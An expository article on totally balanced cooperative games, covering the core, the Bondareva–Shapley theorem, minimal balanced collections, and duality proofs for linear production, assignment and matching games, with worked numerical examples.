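# Totally balanced cooperative games: definition, examples and connections to discrete mathematics

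## Coalitions, the core and the meaning of total balancedness

Cooperative game theory studies how people who earn something together can split it. It represents a game only by the amount each possible group could earn without help from outsiders, ignoring how the group earns it. A game is *totally balanced* when every group can divide its earnings so that no smaller group inside it would do better alone. Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik named the class in the late 1960s, in work on markets, and mathematicians have since found the same games in network flows, joint production, risk sharing and graph theory.

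### Games, subgames and the core

A *game* consists of a finite set N of players and a number v(S) for every subset S of N, with v(∅) = 0. The subsets are called *coalitions*, and v(S) is the *worth* of S. One number per coalition is enough because players can transfer payoffs freely among themselves, as with money. A three-player game is a list of seven numbers, one for each non-empty coalition, and a ten-player game is a list of 1,023.

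In an *additive* game, each player has a fixed number, and a coalition's worth is the sum of its members' numbers. Players gain nothing by cooperating in such a game, but additive games matter because every division of money defines one. If player i receives x(i), then coalition S receives x(S), the sum of x(i) over its members.

The *core* of v is the set of divisions x that satisfy

x(N) = v(N), and x(S) ≥ v(S) for every coalition S.

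The equation means that the players hand out exactly what they earn. The inequalities mean that no coalition could leave and pay all its members more. Gillies and Shapley developed the idea in the 1950s, and Vazirani (2023), in *LP-Duality Theory and the Cores of Games*, calls the core the "gold standard" for fair profit sharing. However, "fair" in this sense allows very unequal splits. Suppose a coalition earns 1 if it contains both a and b, and nothing otherwise. Then every split of the 1 between a and b lies in the core, including the one that gives b nothing.

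The core can also be empty. Suppose any two of three players can seize a prize of 1. Then each pair is worth 1, all three together are worth 1, and a single player is worth 0. A core division would have to give every pair at least 1. Adding the payoffs of the three pairs counts each player twice, so the three players would need at least 3/2 in total, but they have only 1.

The *subgame* on a coalition R has the members of R as its players and the subsets of R as its coalitions. Each coalition has the same value as in the original game, so the amount to divide is v(R).

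Often the numbers are costs. In a *cost game*, c(S) is what S would pay to serve itself, and a core division splits c(N) so that x(S) ≤ c(S), meaning that no coalition pays more than its own cost. Since −c is an ordinary game, changing every sign carries one core to the other. *On the Nonemptiness of the Core* (2026) pairs the core with a cost-side "anti-core" through a second translation, which replaces v(S) by v(N) − v(N∖S), the amount by which the total falls when S leaves. This works for a single core but not for subgames, because the new worth of S depends on players outside S. Restricting the new game to R does not give the translation of the old subgame on R, so the change of sign is the safe translation for total balancedness.

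### Linear programming duality

A linear program is the problem of maximising or minimising a linear function under linear constraints. Each linear program has a *dual*. Suppose the first program is to maximise the sum of c(j)y(j) over numbers y(j) ≥ 0 such that, for each i, the sum over j of a(i,j)y(j) equals b(i). Its dual has one variable x(i), of either sign, for each of these equations. The dual is to minimise the sum of b(i)x(i) such that, for each j, the sum over i of a(i,j)x(i) is at least c(j). Take any y and x that meet their constraints. Since each y(j) ≥ 0, the sum of c(j)y(j) cannot fall if we replace each c(j) by the sum over i of a(i,j)x(i), which is at least as large. By the equations, the result equals the sum of b(i)x(i), so no value of the maximisation exceeds any value of the minimisation. Strong duality is the further fact that if both programs have solutions meeting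 their constraints, both reach their optimum and the two optimal values are equal.

### The Bondareva–Shapley theorem

A *balanced collection* on N is a family of coalitions with positive weights λ(S) such that, for each player, the weights of the coalitions containing that player add up to 1. Any partition of N qualifies, with all weights equal to 1. The three pairs among three players qualify too, with weight 1/2 each, because every player belongs to two of them. Shapley and Shubik (1968), in *On Market Games*, interpret λ(S) as the fraction of participation that each member of S devotes to S, which then earns λ(S)v(S). The weighted worth of a balanced collection is the total income of these part-time coalitions.

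**Theorem.** The core of v is non-empty exactly when, for every balanced collection on N,

the sum of λ(S)v(S) over the collection ≤ v(N).

For the proof, consider the linear program for the best part-time schedule. It has a variable λ(S) ≥ 0 for every non-empty coalition S, and it maximises the sum of λ(S)v(S) subject to the constraint that, for each player, the weights of the coalitions containing that player add up to 1. Its dual has one variable x(i) per player and minimises x(N) subject to x(S) ≥ v(S) for every coalition S. The optimal value of the dual is therefore the smallest sum of money that could keep every coalition content.

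Both programs are feasible. Putting weight 1 on N and 0 on every other coalition satisfies the first, and giving every player a very large amount satisfies the dual. By strong duality, the two optimal values are the same number M. The dual constraint x(N) ≥ v(N) gives M ≥ v(N). A core division exists exactly when v(N) is enough to satisfy every coalition, that is, when M = v(N). Since M ≥ v(N), this happens exactly when M ≤ v(N), which means that no balanced collection has a weighted worth above v(N).

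A game is *balanced* when it passes this test. The proof also shows that every game has either a division in the core, which proves the core non-empty, or a balanced collection whose weighted worth exceeds the total available, which proves it empty. In the prize game above, the three pairs form such a collection, because their weighted worth is 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/2 = 3/2 and the total is 1.

Olga Bondareva and Shapley found the theorem independently. According to *On Scarf's theorem for Generalized Cooperative Games* (2025), Bondareva derived it from linear programming duality, while Shapley gave a short proof with convex cones. Shapley's version is in *On balanced sets and cores* (1967). Bartl and Pintér (2022) note in *The κ-core and the κ-balancedness of TU games* that the duality proof is now the textbook one, then extend the theorem to infinitely many players. Unlike in the finite case, the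 linear programs become infinite and one must decide which kind of additivity a division should satisfy. *Full characterization of core for nonlinear optimization games* (2026) recovers the finite theorem as a special case of a duality result for games in which a coalition's worth is the optimum of some optimisation problem.

### Minimal balanced collections

As stated, the theorem's condition involves infinitely many checks, since a large collection can have many different systems of weights. It is enough to check the *minimal* balanced collections, those that contain no smaller balanced collection on the same players. This is because the schedules λ that satisfy the equations form a bounded region with flat sides, and a linear function on such a region reaches its maximum at a corner. At a corner, the 0-1 membership vectors of the active coalitions are linearly independent. Kroupa and Studený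 (2018), in *Facets of the Cone of Totally Balanced Games*, prove that this independence is equivalent to minimality. Independence also makes the weights unique and limits the collection to at most n coalitions, because n-dimensional space contains at most n linearly independent vectors.

There are five minimal balanced collections on three players a, b and c, not counting {N}. We write ab for the coalition of a and b.

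| Collection | Weights | Condition on the game |
|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 1, 1, 1 | v(a) + v(b) + v(c) ≤ v(abc) |
| a, bc | 1, 1 | v(a) + v(bc) ≤ v(abc) |
| b, ac | 1, 1 | v(b) + v(ac) ≤ v(abc) |
| c, ab | 1, 1 | v(c) + v(ab) ≤ v(abc) |
| ab, ac, bc | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | ½[v(ab) + v(ac) + v(bc)] ≤ v(abc) |

So a three-player game has a nonempty core exactly when it satisfies these five inequalities. Four of the five collections are partitions, and their inequalities mean only that the players cannot increase their total worth by splitting up. The last collection is not a partition, and its inequality is an additional requirement.

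Shapley (1972), in *On Balanced Games Without Side Payments*, gives a picture that makes the list easy to remember. The three players are the corners of a triangle, and each coalition's mark is the centre of gravity of its members: a corner for a single player, the midpoint of a side for a pair, and the centre of the triangle for all three. The minimal balanced collections are the minimal sets of marks whose convex hull contains the centre. The three corners form one such set, and the three midpoints form another. A corner and the midpoint of the opposite side also form one, because the centre lies on the line between them.

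With four players, the weights no longer need to be equal. The coalitions ab, ac, ad and bcd form a minimal balanced collection with weights 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 and 2/3. Multiplying the weights by 3 gives whole numbers, so if we count bcd twice and the other coalitions once, every player appears exactly three times. In *Minimal balanced collections and their application to core stability and other topics*, Laplace Mermoud, Grabisch and Sudhölter (2025) use this to identify balanced collections with regular hypergraphs. A hypergraph is a graph whose edges may join any number of points, and it is regular when every point lies on the same number of edges, counted with repetition. In combinatorics, the weights are called a perfect fractional matching.

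The list of minimal balanced collections depends only on the number of players, so Laplace Mermoud and colleagues generate it once, store it, and test many games against it. They find this faster than solving a linear program for each game, but the method suits small player sets. Vazirani is more critical, judging that the theorem "had no useful algorithmic consequences" because its linear program has a variable for every subset of players and no combinatorial structure to exploit. With 30 players, the program has more than a billion variables. The judgement is harsh, since the theorem is used mainly in proofs, but it explains why so many researchers studying particular games look for a smaller program, such as one built from the edges of a network or the goods in a warehouse.

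### Total balancedness

A game is *totally balanced* when all its subgames, including the whole game, have non-empty cores. Shapley and Shubik gave this definition in a RAND Corporation memorandum in December 1968, which appeared in the *Journal of Economic Theory* as Shapley and Shubik (1969), *On market games*. William Lucas had recently found a ten-player game with no "solution" in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense, a stable set of divisions, which is an older concept than the core. Shapley and Shubik wanted to know whether an ordinary market could generate such a game. They showed that it could, and in the process found that the games generated by markets with money are exactly the totally balanced ones.

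Applying the Bondareva–Shapley theorem to each subgame turns the definition into inequalities. A game is totally balanced exactly when, for every non-empty coalition R and every minimal balanced collection on R with weights λ,

the sum of λ(S)v(S) over the collection ≤ v(R).

Each coalition R has its own family of inequalities, and a game is totally balanced exactly when it satisfies all of them. Some of these inequalities follow from others. Disjoint coalitions S and T form a partition of S ∪ T, so every totally balanced game satisfies v(S) + v(T) ≤ v(S ∪ T), which means that merging disjoint coalitions never reduces their total worth. Each inequality is also linear in v with no constant term, so sums and positive multiples of totally balanced games on the same players are totally balanced.

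Shapley and Shubik express the same condition as an equation between a game v and its *cover*. The cover assigns to each coalition R the largest weighted worth of a balanced collection on R. It is never below v, because R by itself, with weight 1, is a balanced collection on R. It equals v exactly when v is totally balanced. The cover is itself always totally balanced, because replacing each coalition in a balanced collection on R with a balanced collection on that coalition, and multiplying the weights, gives another balanced collection on R. The cover is therefore the smallest totally balanced game lying above v.

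### A totally balanced game with a single core division

Take three players, with each single player worth 0, each pair worth 2 and all three together worth 3.

A single player divides 0 in the only possible way. Two players can split their 2 as (1, 1), or in any other way that leaves neither below 0. For the whole game, a core division must satisfy

x(a) + x(b) ≥ 2, x(a) + x(c) ≥ 2, x(b) + x(c) ≥ 2, and x(a) + x(b) + x(c) = 3.

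The three inequalities add up to 2x(N) ≥ 6, and the equation gives 2x(N) = 6, so each inequality holds with equality. Each pair therefore receives exactly 2, and the remaining player receives 3 − 2 = 1. The division (1, 1, 1) also gives every single player more than 0, so it is the only point of the core, and the game is totally balanced.

The same reasoning works for any game. Whenever a balanced collection has a weighted worth of exactly v(N), every core division must give each coalition in the collection exactly its worth. If the collection is minimal and has as many coalitions as there are players, these amounts determine the division completely. Garcia-Segador, Grabisch and Miranda (2025), in *On the set of balanced games*, determine which games have a single-point core.

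In this example, 3 is the smallest worth of the three-player coalition for which the core is nonempty. If that worth were 2.99, the core would be empty, although all the smaller subgames would still have nonempty cores. If it were 3.3, the core would be a small triangle with corners at (0.7, 1.3, 1.3) and its two rearrangements. The game also fails convexity, the stronger condition that v(S) + v(T) ≤ v(S ∪ T) + v(S ∩ T), because for S = ab and T = ac the left side is 4 and the right side is 3.

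### A balanced game that is not totally balanced

Now take four players a, b, c and d, with v(N) = 3/2. Any other coalition is worth 1 if it contains at least two of a, b and c, and 0 otherwise.

The division (1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 0) distributes a total of 3/2. Any coalition with two of a, b and c receives at least 1, and no coalition receives less than 0, so the division lies in the core and the game is balanced. But the subgame on a, b and c is the earlier prize game, where each pair is worth 1, as is the trio. With weight 1/2 on each pair, the weighted worth is 3/2, which exceeds the trio's worth, so this subgame has an empty core. It is the only such subgame, but it is enough to prevent the game from being totally balanced.

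Shapley and Shubik describe a similar game, in which the four players together earn 2 and the division that pays 1/2 to each is in the core. In the version with 3/2, the demands of the three pairs force a, b and c to receive at least 3/2 between them, which is the entire total. So every core division pays d nothing, even though the arrival of d raises the total from 1 to 3/2.

The cover explains this. It changes only v(abc), raising it from 1 to 3/2, which is what a, b and c would earn if each pair could operate half-time. In the cover, d adds nothing to any coalition. This change does not affect the core of the whole game, because a balanced game and its cover always have the same core. A core division of a balanced game pays every coalition S at least v(S), so for any balanced collection on R it pays R at least the weighted worth of the collection. It therefore satisfies the core constraints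 of the cover too.

### What the condition on subgames adds

Total balancedness matters when players can leave. If the full group is all that matters and is certain to stay together, there is little reason to require more than a nonempty core. In the four-player game, a, b, c and d can settle on (1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 0), but if d leaves, the other three have 1 to share and no division that every pair will accept. In the three-player game, any one player can leave and the other two can still divide their 2. Total balancedness guarantees that, whoever leaves, the remaining players have a division that no group among them can improve on, though it may give some of them less than they had before.

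Games that are balanced but not totally balanced also arise in applications. *Least cores in energy community games* (2025) gives an example in its model of an energy community, where users and an aggregator share the benefit. In this model, the core is non-empty exactly when it contains the division that gives the aggregator the entire benefit.

### How mathematicians prove that a game is totally balanced

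Checking the core inequalities one by one is impractical when there are many players, so most proofs use the way v(S) is defined. Suppose each coalition's worth is the optimal value of a linear program whose right-hand side is the sum of its members' resources. An optimal dual solution for the full player set then gives a price for each resource, and paying players for their resources at those prices gives a division in the core. The same argument applies to every subgame, so the game is totally balanced. The argument does not show which other games are totally balanced.

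Explicit constructions settle that second matter by turning any totally balanced game into a market, a flow network or a list of additive games that reproduces its values. Kroupa and Studený collect several such results, including Ehud Kalai and Eitan Zemel's theorem that a game is totally balanced exactly when it is the minimum of finitely many additive games.

Linear programs allow fractional solutions, such as half a truck. When coalitions have to act in whole units, the duality argument works only if the program has an optimal solution in whole numbers, so proofs depend on the integrality of linear programs, a subject that leads to perfect graphs. A small game like the four-player one above can show that one property does not imply another, but not how common such failures are. For a handful of players, a computer can list every inequality that defines the class. This settles those cases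 but can only suggest what to try to prove for larger numbers of players.

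## Duality proofs: linear production and assignment games

In many games, a coalition's worth is the optimal value of a practical problem, such as what to produce or whom to pair with whom. This problem can be written as a linear program much smaller than the one behind the Bondareva–Shapley theorem. For linear production games and assignment games, its optimal dual solutions give divisions in the core.

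### Owen's linear production game

Owen (1975), in *On the core of linear production games*, studied players who pool resources and turn them into goods that sell at fixed market prices. One unit of product j uses A(i,j) units of resource i and sells for c(j). Player k owns B(i,k) units of resource i, and a coalition S holds b(i,S), the sum of its members' amounts. The worth v(S) is the highest revenue S can reach by choosing quantities z(j) ≥ 0:

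maximise the sum of c(j)z(j), where for each resource i the sum over j of A(i,j)z(j) is at most b(i,S).

Fractional quantities are allowed, and unused resources are worth nothing. Every product with a positive price needs some resource, so revenue is bounded.

The dual has a price y(i) ≥ 0 for each resource:

minimise the sum of y(i)b(i,S), where for each product j the sum over i of y(i)A(i,j) is at least c(j).

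Unlike the dual variables in the Bondareva–Shapley proof, these prices cannot be negative, because the resource limits are inequalities, which allow a coalition to leave resources unused. The dual constraints require the resources used to make each product to cost at least what the product sells for, so nobody could profit by buying resources and producing.

**Theorem (Owen).** Let y be an optimal solution of the dual for the full player set N. Paying each player the value of their resources at prices y gives a core division.

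Let x(k) be the sum over i of y(i)B(i,k), which is the value of player k's resources at prices y. Resources add up across players, so x(S) is the sum of y(i)b(i,S) for every coalition S. When S = N, this is the optimal value of the dual, which equals v(N) by strong duality. For a smaller S, the prices y may not be optimal, but they still satisfy the dual constraints, because those constraints contain only A and c, which are the same for every coalition. So x(S) is at least the minimum of the dual for S, which is v(S).

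The theorem also implies total balancedness. In the subgame on any coalition R, the members keep their resources, and the technology and market prices stay the same. The subgame is therefore also a linear production game, so it has a core division by the theorem. The resource prices for R may differ from those for N, since a resource that is scarce for N can be plentiful for R.

*Avoiding unfairness of Owen allocations in linear production processes* (Perea, Puerto and Fernández, 2012) gives an example with three players, four resources and two products, which sell for 1 and 2.

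| Resource | Needed for product 1 | Needed for product 2 | Player 1 owns | Player 2 owns | Player 3 owns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Together the players can make two units of product 1 and one unit of product 2, for a revenue of 4. At resource prices of 1, 0, 2 and 0, the resources needed to make each product cost exactly its selling price, and the players' combined resources cost 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 4. Because the production plan and the prices give the same value, both are optimal. The payoffs are 3 for player 1, 0 for player 2 and 1 for player 3.

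This calculation needed four prices, and it would still need only four with a thousand players. *Linear Production Games with Non-transferable Utilities* (2025) attributes the practical influence of Owen's result to this, since duality produces a core division as well as proving that one exists.

The theorem is still commonly used. *From Individual to Shared Ownership* (2026) applies it to players who invest jointly in capacity, where each player brings a demand in every period. A player's payoff is the sum over all periods of their demand multiplied by that period's dual price. The dual prices of the capacity constraints do not enter the payoffs because no player brings capacity into the game. Some coefficients in this program are negative because buying capacity relaxes a constraint, but Owen's proof still applies because it does not use the signs of the entries of A.

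### Core divisions that the prices miss

Player 2 receives nothing in the example, even though players 1 and 3 can produce nothing without player 2, because the optimal plan leaves some of each of player 2's two resources unused. The revenue from an optimal plan is at most the value of the resources it uses, which is at most the value of all the resources. By strong duality, the revenue equals the value of all the resources, so any resource that is not used up must have price zero. Linear programmers call this *complementary slackness*.

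The core allows player 2 to receive much more. Players 1 and 2 can earn 3 together, players 2 and 3 can earn 1 together, and every other coalition except N earns nothing. So even the division (0, 4, 0), which gives player 2 everything, is in the core.

A glove game shows the same gap with only two players. Player 1 owns two left gloves, player 2 owns one right glove, and a pair sells for 1. Each player alone earns 0 and together they earn 1, so every split of the 1 is in the core. The dual problem is to minimise 2y(L) + y(R) over nonnegative prices with y(L) + y(R) ≥ 1. Its only solution is y(L) = 0 and y(R) = 1, which gives player 2 the whole amount.

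Suppose player 1 throws one left glove away. No coalition's worth changes, so the game and its core stay the same. But the dual problem is now to minimise y(L) + y(R), and every pair of non-negative prices adding up to 1 is optimal, so the dual prices produce every core division. The set of divisions produced by dual prices, usually called the *Owen set*, therefore depends on how the players' resources are described, whereas the core depends only on the worths v(S).

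Perea and colleagues base a remedy on this observation. They let players discard leftovers before computing prices, which guarantees that anyone whose resources are needed in some optimal plan receives a positive payoff in at least one of the resulting divisions. They also show that meeting this guarantee sometimes requires divisions outside the core. Suppose two players own one left glove each and a third owns the only right glove. The third player can make a pair with either of the others, so every core division gives both owners of left gloves nothing, even though making a pair requires one of their gloves.

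Owen asked what happens when the economy grows by *replication*, which replaces each player with several identical copies. In the original glove game, two copies of each player are enough to remove the extra core divisions. The replicated game has four left gloves and two right gloves, and the total is 2. One owner of left gloves and both owners of right gloves can already earn 2, so the other owner of left gloves must receive 0. By symmetry, both owners of left gloves receive 0, and the owners of right gloves share the total of 2. Removing one right glove lowers the total by 1, so neither of them can receive more than 1, and each gets exactly 1, as at the dual prices.

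Owen proved that a finite number of copies is always enough when the linear program is non-degenerate. In a degenerate program, more constraints hold with equality at an optimal plan than are needed to determine it. Owen gave a degenerate example in which the core approaches the dual payoffs only in the limit. In *On the Core and Dual Set of Linear Programming Games* (1984), Dov Samet and Eitan Zemel found a necessary and sufficient condition for a finite number of copies to be enough, and another for the core and the dual payoffs to coincide without any copies.

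There is a short proof that the core coincides with the set of optimal dual solutions when each player owns one unit of a resource that nobody else has, and each product j uses one unit from every member of some coalition T(j). The matrix A then contains only zeros and ones. *Full characterization of core for nonlinear optimization games* treats programs of this type, with continuous quantities, as the linear case that Samet and Zemel had already solved. The coalition T(j) can make one unit of product j, so a core division x satisfies x(T(j)) ≥ v(T(j)) ≥ c(j), which gives the dual constraint for product j. No payoff is negative, because a single player can always earn at least 0. So x satisfies every dual constraint, and since its total, v(N), is the dual optimum, x is an optimal dual solution.

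Every totally balanced game with no negative worths can be written as a linear production game. For each coalition T, we define a product that uses one unit from each member of T and sells for v(T). A production plan for S is then a part-time schedule of coalitions inside S. The highest revenue from such a plan is the cover of v at S, which equals v(S) because the game is totally balanced. Deng, Ibaraki and Nagamochi, in *Some Duality Properties of Combinatorial Optimization Games*, credit the equivalence between linear programming games and totally balanced games to Imma Curiel's 1988 doctoral thesis. They warn that the conversion takes exponential time and space, so it is little help in judging how hard it is to compute a core division.

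In a maximum-flow game, players own pipes and a coalition earns the largest flow it can send from a source to a sink. Gamble and Pazgal (1995) list these games among those whose core equals the set of dual optima (the Owen set), but *Equitable Core Imputations for Max-Flow, MST and b-Matching Games* (2024) presents one with a core division outside that set. A version of the glove game may explain the discrepancy. Suppose player 1's pipe of capacity 2 is connected in series to player 2's pipe of capacity 1. The players again earn 1 together and nothing alone, but player 2's pipe is the only bottleneck, so the Owen set leaves out most of the core. Gamble and Pazgal presumably have a restricted version in mind, such as one in which each player owns one pipe of capacity 1.

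### The assignment game

Shapley and Shubik had used duality in 1971, in *The Assignment Game I*, for a market with indivisible goods. Each seller owns one house and each buyer wants one. The number a(i,j) is how much more buyer j values seller i's house than seller i does, or 0 if the buyer does not value it more. If they trade, they gain a(i,j) between them, and the price only determines how they share it. A coalition's worth is the largest total gain its members can make by trading in separate seller–buyer pairs, so a coalition of only sellers or only buyers is worth 0.

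Such a set of separate pairs is a *matching*. To find the best one by linear programming, let z(i,j) ≥ 0 be the fraction of house i that goes to buyer j:

maximise the sum of a(i,j)z(i,j), where each seller's fractions add up to at most 1 and each buyer's fractions add up to at most 1.

The dual has a number u(i) ≥ 0 for each seller and w(j) ≥ 0 for each buyer:

minimise the sum of all u(i) and w(j), where u(i) + w(j) ≥ a(i,j) for every seller i and buyer j.

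Only whole matchings count toward a coalition's worth in this game. If fractional matchings were also allowed, this would be a linear production game with a 0-1 matrix, where each player owns one unit of their own participation and each pair is a product. The preceding argument would then show that the core equals the set of dual optima. To use that argument here, the proof needs to show that allowing fractions never raises the total.

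### Why fractions do not help

The feasible fractions z form a *polytope*, a bounded region with flat sides. A polytope is *integral* if all its corners have whole-number coordinates. The maximum occurs at a corner, so if this polytope is integral, some whole matching is as good as any fractional one.

Integrality here comes from the matrix of the assignment program being *totally unimodular*, which means that every square submatrix has determinant 0, 1 or −1. The matrix has a row for each player and a column for each seller–buyer pair, with ones in the rows of that seller and that buyer and zeros elsewhere.

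We show that this matrix is totally unimodular by induction on the size of its square submatrices. A submatrix of size 1 has determinant 0 or 1. For a larger one, suppose that every smaller square submatrix has determinant 0, 1 or −1. If some column contains only zeros, the determinant is 0. If some column contains a single 1, expanding along that column gives the determinant of a smaller submatrix, up to sign. Otherwise every column contains two ones, one in a seller's row and one in a buyer's row. The sum of the sellers' rows then equals the sum of the buyers' rows, so the rows are linearly dependent and the determinant is 0. Only this last case uses the division into two sides.

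At a corner of the polytope, as many linearly independent constraints hold with equality as there are variables. The nonzero variables therefore solve a square system of equations whose matrix is a submatrix of the original and whose right-hand sides are all 1. The determinant of this submatrix is not 0, so it is 1 or −1. By Cramer's rule, each variable is an integer divided by this determinant, and so is itself an integer. The constraints allow only the integers 0 and 1, so the corner is a matching.

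Núñez and Rafels, in *A Survey on Assignment Markets*, trace the use of this fact in economics to Koopmans and Beckmann, who studied the assignment of industrial plants to locations in 1957. Koopmans and Beckmann relied on Birkhoff's 1946 theorem, which covers the case with equal numbers on both sides and everyone matched. Hoffman and Kruskal's theorem, as Vazirani states it, says that a matrix of zeros, ones and minus ones is totally unimodular exactly when the region {a ≤ Az ≤ b, c ≤ z ≤ d} is integral for every choice of whole-number bounds. For a single set of bounds, total unimodularity is sufficient for integrality but not necessary. Vazirani (2022), in *Cores of Games via Total Dual Integrality*, uses a weaker condition to prove integrality for games on graphs whose matrices are not totally unimodular.

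**Theorem (Shapley and Shubik).** The core of an assignment game is exactly the set of optimal solutions of the dual.

Let (u, w) be an optimal dual solution. Its total is the optimal value of the linear program, which is v(N) because some optimal solution is a matching. The worth v(S) of any coalition S is the sum of a(i,j) over disjoint pairs in S. The dual constraints give each pair at least a(i,j) and each player at least 0, so S receives at least v(S), and (u, w) is in the core. Conversely, a core allocation gives each player at least 0 and each pair at least a(i,j), so it satisfies the dual constraints. Its total is v(N), the minimum of the dual, so it is optimal.

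Every subgame of an assignment game is an assignment game with fewer rows and columns, so assignment games are totally balanced.

The theorem also makes the core easier to find. With 20 sellers and 20 buyers there are more than a trillion coalitions, but only the constraints for the 400 seller-buyer pairs and the 40 single players matter. Shapley and Shubik remark that the core of a large assignment game may be easier to compute than the worths of all its coalitions.

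In a core division, each pair in an optimal matching shares exactly its own gain, with no payments to third parties, and players without a partner receive nothing. Adding u(i) to seller i's valuation of their house gives a price for it, and at these prices every buyer can choose the house that gives them the largest gain. If several houses tie, the buyers can break the ties so that no two take the same one. The core is therefore also the set of outcomes of competitive markets with posted prices.

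### A market with two sellers and two buyers

Take a market with these gains from trade:

| | Buyer 1 | Buyer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Seller 1 | 8 | 5 |
| Seller 2 | 6 | 4 |

Matching seller 1 with buyer 1 and seller 2 with buyer 2 gives 8 + 4 = 12. The other full matching gives 5 + 6 = 11. Selling half of each house to each buyer gives the average of the two, 11.5, so splitting the houses does not raise the total above 12.

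Let s and t be the payoffs of sellers 1 and 2. Buyer 1 then receives 8 − s and buyer 2 receives 4 − t. The two pairs that do not trade impose the remaining conditions:

- seller 1 and buyer 2 need s + (4 − t) ≥ 5, so s − t ≥ 1;
- seller 2 and buyer 1 need t + (8 − s) ≥ 6, so s − t ≤ 2.

No payoff may be negative, so 0 ≤ t ≤ 4 and 0 ≤ s ≤ 8. The bounds on s follow from the others, and the core is

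1 ≤ s − t ≤ 2, 0 ≤ t ≤ 4.

In a plot of s against t, this is a parallelogram with corners (1, 0), (2, 0), (6, 4) and (5, 4). It is long in the direction in which both sellers' payoffs rise together, because the difference between these payoffs can vary by only 1, while the general level of prices can vary by 4.

| Division | Seller 1 | Seller 2 | Buyer 1 | Buyer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for both sellers | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
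| Best for both buyers | 1 | 0 | 7 | 4 |
| Midpoint | 3.5 | 2 | 4.5 | 2 |

Shapley and Shubik prove that some core division gives all sellers their highest core payoffs at once, even though they compete for the same buyers. The proof combines two core divisions by giving each seller the larger of their two payoffs and each buyer the smaller. Consider seller i and buyer j. Buyer j's new payoff comes from one of the two divisions, and seller i now gets at least as much as in that division, so together they still receive at least a(i,j). If they are partners in an optimal matching, their payoffs added up to a(i,j) in both old divisions, so the seller's larger payoff goes with the buyer's smaller one and they still share exactly a(i,j). The new division is therefore in the core. Repeating the step brings all sellers to their maximum together, and the same argument works for buyers. No two core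 divisions are further apart than the one best for sellers and the one best for buyers.

Demange and Leonard independently showed that a player's highest core payoff equals the amount by which the total falls if that player leaves. Without seller 1, the best trade is worth 6, so seller 1's highest core payoff is 12 − 6 = 6. Without buyer 1, it is worth 5, so buyer 1's is 12 − 5 = 7. Núñez and Rafels explain that this matters for auctions because, at the buyers' best division, the price a buyer pays depends only on what the market could earn without that buyer, so buyers gain nothing by lying about their valuations. The midpoint in the table is Thompson's "fair division point", which can be found by solving three linear programs.

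Cores of larger assignment games have similar shapes. Thomas Quint proved in 1991 that the sellers' payoffs in the core always form a region defined by bounds on single payoffs and on differences between two payoffs. He also proved that every non-empty region of this type with non-negative bounds on single payoffs is the core of some assignment game.

Vazirani uses complementary slackness to determine which players can earn money in the core. A player receives a positive payoff in some core division exactly when that player has a partner in every optimal matching. A pair can receive more than its own gain exactly when it belongs to no optimal matching. In the two-by-two market, seller 1 and buyer 2 would gain 5 by trading with each other, but they can receive up to 6 in the core because the optimal matching pairs each of them with someone else. Shapley and Shubik's example with rows (0, 2,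 0), (2, 0, 2) and (0, 2, 0) has four optimal matchings. Only seller 2 and buyer 2 have partners in all of them, and the only core division gives these two players 2 each and everyone else nothing.

Shapley and Shubik had some reservations about the core as a theory of bargaining. They examined a horse market that the economist Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk had invented in the nineteenth century, with eight sellers, ten buyers and identical horses. Five horses change hands, for a total gain of $57, at a common price between $21 and $21.50. The lower limit comes from the sixth-strongest buyer, who values a horse at $21 and does not get one. If that buyer left, the limit would fall to $20, so the sellers have a reason to pay the buyer to stay, but the buyer gets nothing in the core. The core also does not reflect the sellers' power to stop all trade by acting together, because they earn 0 as a coalition.

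New arrivals can also hurt existing players. An extra buyer never raises any other buyer's best core payoff. *Assignment games with population monotonic allocation schemes* (2022) examines the smaller class of assignment games in which payoffs can be chosen so that nobody loses as a coalition grows.

### Matching games and bipartite graphs

Matching games generalize assignment games by dropping the distinction between sellers and buyers. The players are the vertices of a graph, each edge has a nonnegative value, and a coalition earns the largest total value of a matching among its members. Vazirani's example is a tennis club that enters doubles teams in a tournament. If every team needs one woman and one man, this is an assignment game, but if any two members can play together, the core can be empty.

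Let three players form a triangle in which every edge has value 1. Only one pair can form at a time, so the three players together earn 1. This is the prize game again, and its core is empty. The linear program reaches 3/2 by putting 1/2 on each edge, which uses each player exactly once. The matrix for the triangle has determinant 2 or −2, depending on the order of the rows, so Cramer's rule can now produce halves. The optimal dual solution gives each player 1/2, which satisfies every pair but adds up to 3/2, more than the 1 the players have to divide.

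A graph is *bipartite* if its vertices can be split into two groups so that every edge joins a vertex in one group to a vertex in the other. Equivalently, the graph contains no cycle of odd length.

**Theorem.** The matching game on a graph is totally balanced for all edge values exactly when the graph is bipartite.

If the graph is bipartite, we can call one group sellers and the other buyers, and give value 0 to any seller–buyer pair without an edge. The matching game is then an assignment game, so it is totally balanced. If the graph is not bipartite, it contains a cycle through 2k + 1 players for some k ≥ 1. If every edge has value 1, these players earn exactly k, because a matching among them has at most k pairs and the cycle contains k disjoint edges. The edges of the cycle, each with weight 1/2, form a balanced collection because every player lies on two of them. Their weighted worth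 is (2k + 1)/2 = k + 1/2, which exceeds k, so the subgame on these players has an empty core by the Bondareva–Shapley theorem.

The proof also shows that if a graph is not bipartite, the game with every edge value equal to 1 is not totally balanced. Deng and colleagues prove the theorem for edge values of 1, and *Totally balanced combinatorial optimization games* (Deng, Ibaraki, Nagamochi and colleagues, 2000) includes totally balanced matching games among its examples. With other edge values, a graph with odd cycles may still give a totally balanced game. One example is a triangle with edge values 3, 1 and 1, where the two players on the edge worth 3 can take 1.5 each and leave the third with nothing.

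Requiring only the whole game to have a non-empty core is a much weaker condition. If a fourth player is joined to one corner of the triangle by an edge of value 1, two pairs can form at once, and giving everyone 1/2 is a core division, even though the game on the triangle alone still has an empty core. The same division works in any graph where all edges have value 1 and a matching can include everyone.

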